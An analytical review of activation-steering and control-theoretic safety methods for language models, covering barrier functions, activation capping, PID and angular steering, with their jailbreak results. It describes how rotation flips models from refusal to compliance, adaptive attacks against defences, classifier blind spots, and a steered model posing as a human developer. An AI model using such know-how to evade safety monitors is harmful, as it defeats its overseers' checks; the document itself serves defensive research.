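In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) tested how disturbances travel through DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They made very small changes to the vectors that represent the prompt and compared the resulting texts. The model always output the highest-scoring token, so any difference between two runs came from the disturbance.

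In about 90 per cent of the pairs, the two runs began with identical tokens. The distance between their current vectors sometimes shrank while the tokens matched. Then one token differed, and the runs separated quickly. The disturbance had survived in what the model had stored for earlier tokens, so someone who watched only the current vector might have wrongly concluded that it was dying out.

Jaca and colleagues then limited how far back each token could attend. When a token could attend only to itself, the runs never diverged. With a very short window, they diverged almost at once. With an intermediate window, the disturbed prompt left the window before it had changed any token, so the runs never diverged. With a long window, they diverged after a delay. This is good evidence that attention to past tokens carries the disturbance forward.

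They conclude that a single hidden vector does not capture the effective state, and compare language models with delay systems, in which the next value depends on a stretch of past values. Their broader claim that language models show signs of chaos is less secure, because it rests on trajectories from one small model, and they acknowledge that the jumps between discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of the usual measure of chaos. The conclusion about the state does not depend on the claim about chaos, because any transformer's attention reads stored results from earlier tokens.

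A drift rule such as D(next) = 0.9 D + 0.5 uses only the current value of D, but two conversations with the same D can have different futures. D may be low in one because the conversation has been calm throughout, and low in the other because the controller has just pushed it down, while thousands of cached vectors still reflect what happened before.

A controller can be useful without the complete state. A thermostat works without a model of the air currents in a room because temperature summarises what matters well enough. It is an open question whether any measurement of a language model summarises a behavioural tendency in the same way, and steering makes this harder to answer because it changes the measurement directly.

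### Controllability

Control theorists call a system controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other. The troublesome two-variable system is controllable, even though no controller that pushes in proportion to the reading can stabilise it. From r = 1 and s = 0, a first push of -6.05 and a second of 5.445 bring both variables to exactly zero. But between the pushes r is at -4.95 and s at 6.05, and choosing the pushes requires knowing both variables exactly.

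Soatto and colleagues ask whether someone can bring a chatbot to any "state of mind" by choosing its prompts. They restrict the question to meaningful text and define a meaning as a class of sentences that a trained scoring function treats as equivalent. They argue that a well-trained model can reach any meaning, though perhaps with a small probability. They then adopt a stricter definition of controllability, which requires the model to reach the meaning almost certainly. Under their assumptions about well-trained models and chatbots, they derive conditions for this and argue that current models largely meet them.

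This result covers control through text input, not through direct changes to activations. It also does not guarantee what the model does on the way to the target, how long it takes to get there, or whether it stays there. Soatto and colleagues leave closed-loop stability outside their scope and call their paper a provisional first attempt.

Controllability in a chatbot can help adversaries as well as operators, because any user who can write prompts can use it. If a skilled adversary can lead the model to any meaning, the operator's controller has to work against that adversary's prompts. Soatto and colleagues argue that a designer can still build in safeguards that keep the model away from undesirable states, much as a robot plans a path around obstacles. But the toy equation has a constant input of 0.5, which poorly describes an adversary who studies the controller and adapts to it.

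### Low-dimensional trajectories

The size of the state would matter less if activations kept to a small part of the available space, and there is some evidence that they do. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded the last token's vector at 64 points in Llama 3.1 8B, two in each of its 32 layers, for 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Each vector has 4,096 numbers, but the vectors' paths through the layers still had a clear, curved shape when compressed to two dimensions. It also took fewer dimensions to account for the same share of the variation in later layers than in earlier ones.

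They then tested whether the activations would return to their normal path after being displaced. At one of several layers, they replaced the activation vector with a point from a grid in the plane of greatest variation, with everything outside that plane set to its average. The activations came back fairly close to their normal path after displacement at layer 7, 15 or 23, but often ended far from it after displacement at layer 0 or 31.

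A network that corrects its own deviations leaves less for a controller built on a small model to do, but it could also cancel the controller's steering. Fernando and Guitchounts caution that encoding ordinary Wikipedia text is a simple task, and that more complex tasks may produce richer dynamics. They also note that such abrupt changes to the activations may not show how the model responds to subtler ones.

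Jaca and colleagues found a comparable pattern along a different time axis, from one generated token to the next. The last layer's vectors stayed close to a structure with far fewer than the 1,536 available dimensions, while the first layer's vectors looked more like random ones. Sampling tokens at random disrupted the last layer's structure, which is a concern because deployed chatbots usually sample this way.

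A more basic problem is that trajectories recorded without control cannot show which omitted directions a controller will excite. If the two-variable example starts at s = 0 and runs without control, s stays at zero and the state moves along a straight line as r grows. The system looks one-dimensional however long it is recorded, but the controller's first push moves it off that line.

Methods that rank directions by how much the activations vary along them have a related weakness. A request for help with something dangerous might change the activations mainly along a direction that accounts for only 0.1 per cent of the variation. Compressing the activations to two dimensions would almost certainly discard that direction, even if it determines whether the model refuses.

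Local response tests give better support for a small model because they measure what a disturbance does. Jaca and colleagues varied the initial size of a disturbance and found that its size in the middle layers grew as the 0.993 power of its initial size, where an exactly linear response would give a power of 1. Doubling a small disturbance therefore roughly doubles its effect. A linear model computed from the network is a reasonable approximation in that range, although it may still need as many dimensions as the activations have.

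### The tracking-error bound for Activation-LQR

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) presents Activation-LQR, a method that computes a linear approximation of this kind for every layer and chooses pushes that balance closeness to a target against the size of the push. The paper also proves a limit on how far the activations can stray from a reference path, which is the average activation at each layer over a set of example prompts. This result is one of the clearest statements of the conditions under which a controller's predictions hold in the full network.

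Write δ(k) for the deviation from the reference path at layer k, and |δ(k)| for its size. The theorem then gives

|δ(k)| ≤ |Φ(k,1)| |δ(1)| + Σ |Φ(k,i+1)| ( |ε(i)| + ½ L(i) |δ(i)|² )

where the sum runs over the layers i before k. The printed theorem has L(2) in place of L(i), apparently by mistake, since the corollary that follows it uses L(i).

The first term is the part of the initial deviation that remains at layer k. With the controller, each layer multiplies the deviation by A - K. The Jacobian A is a matrix that describes how small changes in the layer's input change its output, and K is the gain the controller uses to reduce the deviation. Φ(k,1) is the product of the A - K matrices from the first layer to the one before k. If the controller shrinks deviations on the whole, this product gets smaller with depth.

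The term ε(i) is a mismatch in the reference path itself. Each point on the path is an average over many prompts, so no single run has to follow it, and feeding one layer's average into the network does not exactly produce the next layer's average.

The term with L(i) is the approximation error. L(i) measures how sharply layer i curves away from its linear approximation. The error grows with the square of the deviation, so a push that doubles the deviation quadruples this term. The factor Φ(k,i+1) describes how much later layers amplify or shrink an error that enters at layer i.

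Suppose there is only one dimension, with A - K equal to 0.5 at every layer, a mismatch of 0.1 and L equal to 0.2. The bound on the next deviation is then 0.5 d + 0.1 + 0.1 d². A deviation of 2 falls to at most 1.5, then 1.08, then 0.75, and the bound approaches 0.21. It does not reach zero, because every layer adds a new mismatch. But if the deviation starts at 5, the bound rises to 5.1, then 5.25, and keeps growing. For starting deviations above about 4.8, the theorem does not guarantee that the controller brings the activations back, although the real deviation might still shrink.

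The proof assumes that each layer's function has a continuous second derivative and that the quadratic limit on the error holds near the reference path. It also treats each layer as a function of the final token's vector alone, with control applied only at that token. The planning doesn't account for later tokens, although an operator can apply the controller again at each one. The bound therefore covers the path through the layers in a single pass, but not the accumulation of altered vectors in the cache.

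The theorem also assumes a different push from the one the steering rule applies. The theorem's push, -Kδ, responds to the whole deviation from the reference path, while the steering rule's push responds only to how far the activation points along the chosen direction v. Under the steering rule, the matrix that carries deviations forward is A - Kvvᵀ, not A - K. Deviations that do not change the reading along v produce no correction, and the push can add to them as it passes through later layers. This is again the effect of the omitted s. Skifstad and colleagues acknowledge that other features can affect the reading because directions are not perfectly orthogonal, but they report that the approximation is good enough for steering in their experiments.

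A corollary applies the bound to the feature that the controller is meant to hold at a target. Only the part of each error along v counts, so the bound may be much smaller. The feature must equal the target along the reference path, or the bound must include the difference as a further error.

Skifstad and colleagues checked the main bound on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and it held at every layer in ten runs. They estimated L(i) as the largest value they observed in a sample of controlled runs. This estimate will usually cover further runs on similar prompts, so the check is not very demanding. An unusual or hostile prompt could produce activations where the curvature is greater than any in the sample.

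Another test was whether one set of Jacobians can serve many prompts, since recomputing them during generation would be slow. On a scale from 0 to 1, the main directions of Jacobians from different prompts had a similarity of up to about 0.8 in early and late layers, but only around 0.5 in the middle layers, even for prompts on related subjects. The approximation is thus least reliable in the middle of that network, while Fernando and Guitchounts saw the best recovery from displacement in the middle layers of Llama. These results don't conflict, because they come from different models and measure different things. But stability in the middle layers is no evidence that one linear model fits every prompt there.

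### Barrier functions and the meaning of "safe"

An operator may not need to hold a feature at a particular value. It might be enough to keep the activations out of a dangerous region. Control engineers do this with a control barrier function, written h here as is usual, although h stood for an activation vector in the steering formulas. It is a score that is positive inside the safe region, zero at the boundary and negative outside. At every safe state, some available push must satisfy

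rate of change of h ≥ -α(h)

where α is a function that increases with h and is zero at zero. With α(h) = 2h, the score may fall at a rate of up to 1 when h is 0.5, but only 0.1 when h is 0.05. The system can approach the boundary only more and more slowly, and it never crosses. A safety filter built on this rule leaves a planned push unchanged if it satisfies the condition, and otherwise makes the smallest change that does.

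A path that obeys the rule can still come so close to the boundary that a small modelling error might take it across. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a barrier Lyapunov function to enforce a margin ε. One of the paper's functions is V = log(h/(h - ε)), which grows without limit as h falls towards ε. With a margin of 0.1, V is about 0.4 when h is 0.3, 2.4 when h is 0.11 and 4.6 when h is 0.101. A controller that keeps V finite therefore keeps h above the margin.

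They prove that h never falls below its starting value or a chosen clearance level, whichever is lower, and both of these are above the margin. The guarantee lasts as long as the system stays in a region where the safety score is smooth and its slope is never zero. In that region, the filter's push must also be able to reach the last token through attention, because the filter pushes on the first token while the score depends on the last one. Singh and colleagues show that the push can do this for almost all possible weights at any given state, but stress that someone would still have to check it for a particular trained model.

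The theorem sets no limit on the size of the push. The required push grows without bound near places where the score stops responding, which is where a condition on steering strength would fail in a real network. The theorem also excludes prompts that start too close to the boundary or move towards it too fast, and those are probably the prompts that matter most in a deployed system.

Singh and colleagues study an idealised transformer that treats depth as continuous time. It leaves out separate layers, finite precision, token sampling and the rule that tokens attend only to earlier ones. They state that their guarantees are about this model and its score, "not about the behaviour of a deployed LLM".

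Singh and colleagues simulated two tokens on a circle with a single attention head and a toxicity score that they set by hand. The boundary was at h = 0, the margin at 0.1 and the clearance level at 0.3. Over 150 trials, the median closest approach to the boundary was 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with an earlier barrier filter. Neither filter let h fall below zero, but h fell below the margin in 1.3 per cent of the trials with the new filter, even though there were no disturbances. The theorem assumes the push is updated continuously, but a computer updates it in steps, which they consider a plausible cause. If so, the guarantee failed because the implementation only approximated the equations, even in a simulation without a real language model.

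In a deployed system, the score would presumably come from a learned classifier, a separate model trained on examples people have labelled toxic or harmless. The boundary h = 0 is then where the classifier's output reaches a threshold. Suppose the classifier gives a low toxicity score to politely worded instructions for poisoning someone. The filter does nothing because the activations are well inside the "safe" region, and the theorem still holds.

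A larger margin does not necessarily solve this. Singh and colleagues show that if a smooth substitute for a classifier differs from it by at most η, a margin of ε on the substitute leaves a margin of ε - η on the original. Extending this argument from the classifier to harm would require a similar limit on the difference between the classifier's score and the harmfulness of the text, for every activation the system might reach. A test on labelled examples measures only the average error on similar text.

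Active control may also make the classifier less trustworthy. The filter uses the slope of the classifier's score to find the smallest push that satisfies its condition. The push may remove whatever made the text harmful, or it may change only the features the classifier happens to rely on, and the score would be the same in either case.

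## Methods that steer activations directly, and how they perform

Most steering methods tried on real language models require much weaker assumptions than the theorems above. Several use no equation for how activations change. Instead, the designer finds a direction associated with a behaviour, chooses how strongly to push activations along it, and tests the result. A controller designed on a toy model would be worth using only if it worked better than this trial and error.

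Papers disagree about which steering methods use feedback. Here, a loop counts as closed only if a measurement taken during the same run sets the steering strength and later measurements reflect the effects of earlier steering. Even the methods that meet this definition measure an activation or a score based on one, not the behaviour itself. The robot controller in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* comes closer to measuring behaviour. To steer height, it sets the target at twice the initial height and adjusts the coefficients of selected neurons at each timestep according to the remaining gap.

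### Adding or removing a direction

Fixed-vector steering, which adds αv at one layer or several and usually at every token, is open-loop. Directional ablation removes the component along v by projection:

h' = h - (v·h) v

where v has length one. In control terms, this is proportional control with a gain of 1 and a set point of zero.

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, used both techniques as baselines for their own method. They attacked four open models with nine kinds of jailbreak, prompts that try to make a model produce content it would normally refuse. The steering vector was the difference between mean activations on safe and unsafe text, and all steering was done at layer 20. Adding the vector hardly helped. The attacks' success rate went from 19.5 to 19.0 per cent on Gemma 2 9B and from 51.2 to 51.3 per cent on Ministral 8B. The largest improvement was on Qwen2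 1.5B, where the rate fell from 23.9 to 19.1 per cent.

Ablation reduced the success rate on Gemma to 13.6 per cent but left Ministral's at 51.8 per cent. Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also fell from 74.2 to 49.5 per cent, and it refused more harmless requests. One possible reason is that ablation gives every input the same value along v. If safe text normally has a value of 4 and unsafe text has a value of -4, both have a value of 0 after ablation, and later layers can no longer use the difference.

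Fixed vectors can still work well on other tasks. In one of the toxicity experiments described next, a fixed vector cut toxic output by almost half. That experiment steered many layers instead of one, and it measured toxic language rather than compliance with harmful requests. A method's formula alone therefore predicts its performance poorly.

### Varying the strength by token

A fixed vector pushes as hard on a recipe as on an insult. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS), add a gate g to each steered layer, with a value between 0 and 1 for each token:

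h' = (1 - g) h + g T(h)

Here T is any existing steering operation. If T adds λv, the formula becomes h' = h + gλv. With λ = 2, this adds 1.8v for a token whose gate g is 0.9 and 0.1v for one whose gate is 0.05.

The gate is a classifier trained to distinguish 32 toxic sentences from 32 neutral ones. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train it on each sentence's average activation, because it is often unclear which word makes a sentence toxic, but they apply it to single tokens. They first compress the activations to five components, because with so few examples and so many numbers per vector, a classifier could separate the two sets by accidental differences. They steer the output of the attention part of each layer.

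The gates were fitted on unsteered activations. During steering, each gate reads activations that have already been steered at earlier layers. If those earlier pushes have moved a token away from the toxic examples, the gate closes and the next push is weaker. This forms a closed loop across layers, but it regulates only the classifier's estimate of how toxic a token is.

The main experiment used prompts written to provoke toxic text, and a separate classifier scored the continuations. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, toxicity was 25.5 per cent without steering, 13.7 per cent with a fixed vector and 8.6 per cent with the same vector under DSAS. Three other methods that adapt steering to the input scored between 11.4 and 13.2 per cent. On the 7B version, toxicity was 29.4 per cent without steering, 14.2 per cent with a fixed vector and 9.8 per cent with DSAS.

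Ability hardly changed in this comparison because the test limited how far it could fall. For each method, the comparison used the strength that gave the lowest toxicity while staying within two limits relative to the original model. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, could fall by at most 3 per cent. Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model finds a text, could rise by at most 5 per cent on Wikipedia sentences. This is a fair way to compare methods, but it does not show what happens to ability at higher strengths.

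In a demonstration that used bananas in place of toxic content, the gate kept the steering vector from disrupting an unrelated prompt but did not improve the vector's effect on a relevant one. Without the gate, a fixed vector that steered the model away from bananas turned a fairy tale about an old man and his sons into text about programming. With the gate, the fairy tale continued normally. When the prompt was about a monkey eating bananas, the gated model stopped mentioning bananas, but its continuation placed the monkey in a text file and made little sense. The vector had been derived from examples of polite refusals, but the continuation did not resemble one.

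### Rotating within a plane

Steering strength is hard to set partly because activation vectors tend to get longer from layer to layer. Adding a vector that is large relative to the activations at an early layer may have a negligible effect at a late one. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) avoids this problem by rotating the activation vector instead of adding to it.

They compute a difference-of-means direction for refusal at many points in the network and choose the one most similar to the rest as the first axis, b1. The second axis, b2, comes from the direction in which these candidates vary most, after they remove its overlap with b1. If p is the part of an activation vector h that lies in the plane of b1 and b2, and |p| is its length, then rotating to a target angle θ gives

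h' = h - p + |p| (cos θ b1 + sin θ b2)

Suppose p has coordinates 3 and 4 in the plane, so its length is 5. A target of 0° changes the coordinates to 5 and 0, and a target of 180° changes them to -5 and 0. The components outside the plane stay the same, and so does the length of the whole vector.

The set point is an angle. The method rotates each token's vector twice in each layer, after the normalisation steps that rescale the vector before attention and before the multilayer perceptron. An adaptive version rotates only vectors that already point somewhat towards b1. The layer computes its update f(x) from the rotated vector, but the residual stream itself is not rotated, so the method has to repeat the correction at every normalisation. Later measurements include the effects of earlier rotations, which forms a closed feedback loop across layers.

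Vu and Nguyen built the plane from 416 harmful and 512 harmless instructions and tested the adaptive version on another 104 harmful ones. As they moved the target around the circle in 10° steps, six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters went from refusing to complying and back, although the effect was weak in Gemma 2 9B. Asked for a hoax website, Qwen2.5 7B refused at 20°, seemed unwilling at first but then partly complied at 100°, and complied at 200°. Rotation in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models, which is good evidence that the chosen plane is related to refusal.

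Qwen2.5 3B did worse on every benchmark when the target angle was between 160° and 280°. Vu and Nguyen attribute this to a competing feature in the steering plane. If they are right, this is control spillover, even though they chose the plane to exclude other features.

### Activation capping on the Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied persona drift, in which a chatbot slips from its usual helpful manner into another character. Their remedy, activation capping, corrects an activation when its value along one direction falls too low, and leaves it unchanged while that value is in the normal range.

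To find the direction, the researchers had models answer questions in 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost, with 1,200 responses for each role. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each role's responses to get one vector per role. The Assistant Axis at a given layer is the model's average activation when it behaves normally minus the average of the vectors from responses in which it fully played a role. A high value along the axis means the model is close to its default character.

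They then tested whether the axis affects behaviour by adding a fixed vector along it at a middle layer and at every token. Steering towards the Assistant end made the models give harmful replies to jailbreaks less often. Steering the other way made them more likely to stop identifying as AIs. When steered this way, a Qwen model given the role of a debugger introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

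Capping applies the following rule, in which v is the axis and τ the threshold:

h' = h - v min(v·h - τ, 0)

If v has length one and the threshold is 10, a reading v·h of 12 stays unchanged, because the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0. If the reading is 7, the minimum of -3 and 0 is -3, so the rule adds 3v and the reading becomes 10. Despite its name, the method sets a floor. It works like the proportional control in directional ablation, but it acts only below the set point, which is a typical value instead of zero.

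Lu and colleagues calibrated the threshold on 912,000 rollouts (complete sampled responses), some from the normal Assistant and others from models playing various roles. They tried thresholds at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the readings, and the 25th best balanced reducing harmful replies against preserving ability. They also report that the average Assistant response lies at about the 25th percentile. This is puzzling because the axis points towards the Assistant and many of the rollouts were role-plays, so the Assistant's average should be near the top. They may have counted percentiles down from the Assistant end.

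Whichever way they counted, many ordinary replies must fall somewhat below a threshold near the Assistant's own average, so the controller will also push on conversations in which nothing is wrong. Those pushes may be small, but capping intervenes more often than the term "normal range" suggests.

Capping helped only when it covered several layers at once. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, with the rule applied at every token. This is probably because each layer adds its own update, which can pull the reading back under the floor. Fernando and Guitchounts similarly found that activations they displaced in the middle of Llama 3.1 8B returned towards their usual path. Within the capped range, the rule measures an activation at each layer that already includes the previous layer's correction, so the loop is closed there, but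 later layers run without a cap.

The main test used 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent of the time across the three models studied. When the models received only the harmful questions, they gave harmful replies at most 4.5 per cent of the time. Capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent in Qwen and Llama, the two models for which Lu and colleagues report capping results.

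This is a large effect, but a 60 per cent cut from a starting rate in that range still leaves a rate of 26 to 35 per cent. If each attempt independently succeeds 30 per cent of the time, an attacker who makes five attempts has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Capping therefore seems better suited to limiting accidental drift than to stopping a determined adversary.

They tested the model's instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, the last because they suspected that the cap might weaken its softer skills. They report no loss of performance at the best setting, and some settings slightly improved certain scores. They chose the best setting from a sweep over thresholds and layer ranges, using the same jailbreaks and ability tests that measured its success. The best of many settings usually scores a little better on the tests used to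 select it than it would on new ones, so the figures probably overstate somewhat how well the cap works.

The axis also measures something different from harm. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues asked Qwen to play a role in the first turn and gave it a harmful question in the second. The reading from the first turn correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. A controller that used this reading to hold harm at a chosen level would do badly. The floor requires only that replies near the Assistant end are rarely harmful, as they were in this experiment.

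### PID Steering

Nguyen and colleagues add an integral term to steering to remove the steady-state error of proportional control. In PID Steering (the letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative), r(k) is the difference at layer k between the average activations for two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmless and toxic ones. Ordinary difference-of-means steering would add a multiple of r(k). PID Steering adds

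u(k) = Kp r(k) + Ki [r(0) + ... + r(k-1)] + Kd [r(k) - r(k-1)]

The second term is the integral term, and the third damps rapid changes. Suppose r is a single number with the values 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7 at three successive layers, and the gains Kp, Ki and Kd are 1, 0.05 and 0.01. The push at the third layer is then 0.7 + 0.09 - 0.001 = 0.789.

In the version Nguyen and colleagues tested against toxicity, they steer the toxic prompts at one layer before measuring the difference at the next, so each r(k) reflects the effect of steering at earlier layers. But this happens only on training prompts, and during use the operator just adds the stored vectors u(k).

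Skifstad and colleagues object that the method computes its signals offline, "effectively yielding an open-loop solution". They are right about this form of the method, since a polite prompt gets the same u(k) as an abusive one. The feedback in the design stage still has some value. It is like running a thermostat in a test house, recording when the heating comes on, and programming that schedule into timers for a whole street. The schedule accounts for how a typical house warms up, but the timers won't respond if someone leaves a window open.

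The accompanying theory does contain a dynamical model. It describes the average difference e between the two sets of prompts as

e(k+1) = A(k) [e(k) - u(k)] + w(k)

where A(k) is the average Jacobian of layer k and w(k) is a disturbance that collects the variation between prompts. Nguyen and colleagues tracked how much of the initial difference survived in a randomly initialised network 150 layers deep and in Qwen2.5 3B. Proportional steering left a constant remainder. The integral term removed it but overshot, and the derivative term reduced the overshoot. This is modest evidence that the equation captures how an average over prompts changes with depth. It doesn't tell us whether a single conversation follows the equation, or what happens from one turn to the next.

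In the toxicity test, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B continued 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. A classifier rated 4.17 per cent of Gemma's continuations toxic without steering and 0.51 per cent with PID Steering. For Llama, the rate fell from 5.80 to 0.72 per cent. Perplexity and MMLU scores got slightly worse for both models.

The closest baseline to PID Steering, the same layer-by-layer procedure without the integral and derivative terms, reduced toxicity to 0.68 per cent on Gemma and 1.21 per cent on Llama. The two extra terms reduced it further, but by amounts similar to the reported spread across ten runs, which was about 0.2 points on Gemma and 0.4 to 0.5 on Llama. PID Steering also scored better than the baseline with other toxicity judges, in some cases more clearly. The extra terms probably help a little, but most of the improvement comes from adding vectors at many layers,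 each computed after the earlier ones have been applied.

### Learned barriers and forecasts

Tran and colleagues' BarrierSteer applies a control barrier function to the activations of a real network. They train a small neural classifier to score layer-20 activations, with positive scores for safe text and negative scores for unsafe text. Each token gets the label of its whole response, so the harmless opening of a response that later turns harmful counts as unsafe. This should teach the classifier to recognise some harmful responses early.

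The controller computes the score at every generated token and intervenes when the score is negative. It treats the change in the activation since the previous token as a velocity that it can set freely, and makes the smallest adjustment that satisfies the barrier condition. This is a very simple dynamical model that extends only one token ahead and contains no information about the network's layers.

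In its main experiment, BarrierSteer sets the constant that controls the speed of recovery to 0.01. At this setting, it is good at blocking a sudden step into the unsafe region but slow to leave the region once inside. Suppose the score is linear in the activation and has dropped from 0.2 at the previous token to -0.3. The rule then moves the activation until the score is 0.203, just above its previous level. If the previous score was -0.2 instead, the rule raises the current score only to -0.197, which is still on the unsafe side.

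The loop is closed, but only indirectly. The layers up to the point of measurement never read the altered activation, because the cached results they use come from below the push. The push can therefore affect the next layer-20 activation only by changing which token the model picks. The later layers do cache the altered results, but the controller does not measure them.

The defence cut the success rate of the nine kinds of jailbreak from 51.2 to 0.8 per cent on Ministral, and to below 1.5 per cent on the other three models, when tested with harmful requests that were not in the classifier's training data. The best comparable method, SaP, which keeps activations inside a flat-sided safe region, reduced the rate on Ministral to 23.9 per cent. Because the training data came from the same nine attack types, Tran and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that optimises its prompts against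 the defended model. It succeeded 19.6 per cent of the time on Ministral, compared with 74 per cent without the defence, and 53 per cent on Gemma, compared with 70 per cent.

On Qwen2 1.5B, raising the constant from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 24.8 to 2.7 per cent, but it also lowered the MMLU score from 55.7 to 37.8. The paper says that the method maintains mathematical ability, but on this model GSM8K accuracy fell from 24.9 to 13.0 per cent even with the constant at 0.01. Vector addition, ablation and SaP caused almost the same fall, so the cause may be something all four methods share rather than the barrier.

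Tran and colleagues also tested hybrids that used the trained barrier only to trigger a fixed vector or ablation when the score was negative. These hybrids did much worse than BarrierSteer, so the direction and size of each correction apparently mattered as well as its timing.

A barrier uses the current safety score, whereas Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, try to predict the lowest score still to come. They use reachability analysis, which engineers apply to aircraft and self-driving cars to find the states from which a system will end up somewhere dangerous. If the safety scores over three tokens would be 0.4, 0.3 and -0.2, the value V of the first state is -0.2, the lowest of the three. A controller given V at the first state could act two tokens before the harmful text appeared.

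A neural network trained on recorded responses estimates V from the layer-20 activation of the most recent token. When the estimate falls to a threshold, the controller samples random changes to the activation, limited in size, estimates V for each result, and applies the change with the highest estimate. While the estimate stays above the threshold, the controller leaves the activation unchanged.

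Among these methods, V is the closest thing to a reduced model, because it summarises where the network's own trajectories led. But it doesn't give the next state, and it describes trajectories without control. Estimating V for a pushed activation means assuming that the network will continue as if it had got there unaided, although the cache still holds the results of the original conversation. Karnik and Bansal note that an exact state would have to include the cache, but they leave it out because it grows with every token. They also assume that the model always picks the most likely token, which chatbots usually don't do.

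They tested five open models on prompts that had produced offensive text without steering. On Qwen2 1.5B, the better of their two versions made 84.8 per cent of the responses safe, compared with 33.4 per cent for RE-Control, an earlier method that also learns a value function, and 11.7 per cent for SaP. On gpt-oss-20b, the largest of the five, it made 67.4 per cent safe, compared with about 40 per cent for both baselines. Similarity in meaning between prompt and response fell on every model. Some drop is expected when a response stops going along with an offensive prompt, but one steered response contained a nonsensical question about how it would feel to be "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

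The safety rates may overstate the controller's performance, because the classifier that judged the responses also supplied the scores from which the controller learned V. The controller may have learned to raise that classifier's scores without making the text equally acceptable to people, since the classifier was trained on tweets.

The monitor also raises many false alarms. On Llama 2 7B, it correctly classified 98 per cent of unsafe completions but only 75 per cent of safe ones. If 14 per cent of a model's responses are unsafe, as Llama 2's were on one test set, about three in five alarms will be false. The share would be higher in a deployed system whose users rarely elicit harmful responses.

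### What the methods assume about dynamics

| Method | Measured while the model runs | Where it acts | Loop | Assumption about the network's dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | Nothing | One or more layers, usually every token | Open | None |
| Directional ablation | Component along v | One or more layers | Closed if repeated at later layers | None |
| Angular Steering | Part of the activation in a fixed plane | Before attention and perceptron in every layer | Closed across layers | None, but one plane must suit all layers |
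| DSAS | Classifier's estimate for each token | Attention outputs, every token | Closed across layers | None |
| Activation capping | Component along the Assistant Axis | 8 or 16 neighbouring layers, every token | Closed across the capped layers | None |
| PID Steering | Nothing; it uses stored averages | Every layer | Open in use | The average difference changes almost linearly with depth |
| BarrierSteer | Learned safety score | Layer 20, each generated token | Closed through the choice of token | The controller can set the next change freely |
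| Latent reachability | Predicted worst future score | Layer 20, most recent token | Closed through the choice of token | One vector is enough to predict the outcome |

None of these methods uses an equation for how a behaviour drifts over a conversation. Their designers relied heavily on trials in the network itself to set the steering strength. For example, Lu and colleagues tried different thresholds and layer ranges, and Tran and colleagues chose their constant for its balance of safety and ability. This is sensible, but it means a success can't be credited to a toy model, even if someone had written one down beforehand.

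Suppose a designer believes that a reading along the Assistant Axis follows r(next) = 0.9 r - 0.5 from turn to turn, which would take it down toward -5 without intervention. The designer installs a floor at -1, and the reading stays at -1 as planned. If the equation is wrong and each new message sends the reading straight to -5, whatever it was on the previous turn, the floor still holds it at -1. The floor has to push the reading up by 0.4 per turn in the first case and by 4 in the second, so a designer who records the reading but not the pushes will not find out that the equation was wrong.

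## Experiments: controllers computed on a reduced model and tested in the full network

Researchers have used reduced models to predict how much a particular push would change a later measurement, then applied the push in the full network. This is a more demanding test of an equation than keeping a reading above a minimum. Some of the predictions were very accurate, but none of the controllers tested came from a toy model.

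### A 32-dimensional model of GPT-2-large

In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) built a reduced model of GPT-2-large, which has 36 layers and activation vectors of 1,280 numbers. They treated layers as time steps and the vector of the prompt's last token as the state. For each prompt, they ran the network without altering its activations, recorded this vector at every layer, and computed how a small change to the vector at one layer would change the vector at the next.

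A full description of these changes takes about 1.6 million numbers per layer. Nettasinghe and Joseph keep only 32 directions at each layer. The first is the concept direction, a difference-of-means vector for a concept such as toxicity. To find the other 31, they trace a push along the concept direction through the later layers and keep the directions it spreads into. This choice should reduce spillover. A version with 31 random directions predicted less well.

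The reduced model is

r(next) = A r + B u

where r holds the 32 numbers, u is the strength of the push, and the matrices A and B differ from layer to layer and from prompt to prompt. It predicts a gain for each layer, which is the change in a final score per unit of push at that layer. The score is how far the last token's vector points along the concept direction at the end of the stack. Each prediction multiplies together the matrices of all the layers after the push, so a large error in any of them could spoil it.

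The researchers tested the predictions on ten classification tasks, including sentiment, toxicity and irony. At each layer in turn, they added and subtracted 0.1 times the concept direction on prompts they had not used to build the reduced model, and measured the change in score. The mean rank correlation between predicted and measured gains was about 0.77 for GPT-2, 0.81 for GPT-2-medium and 0.995 for GPT-2-large. A value of 1 would mean that the reduced model ranked all the layers correctly from least to most sensitive.

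The result for GPT-2-large is strong because the measured curves had different shapes. On some tasks the gain rose almost steadily with depth, so a rule that later layers respond more would have done well. On others the gain had a broad peak or plateau, which that rule would miss. But neither the rank correlation nor the ordinary correlation, which is also reported, tests the size of the gains. Both would be 1 even if every predicted gain were twice the true one. Nettasinghe and Joseph also average the gains over prompts before comparing them, so the figures do not show how well the model predicts the response to any single prompt.

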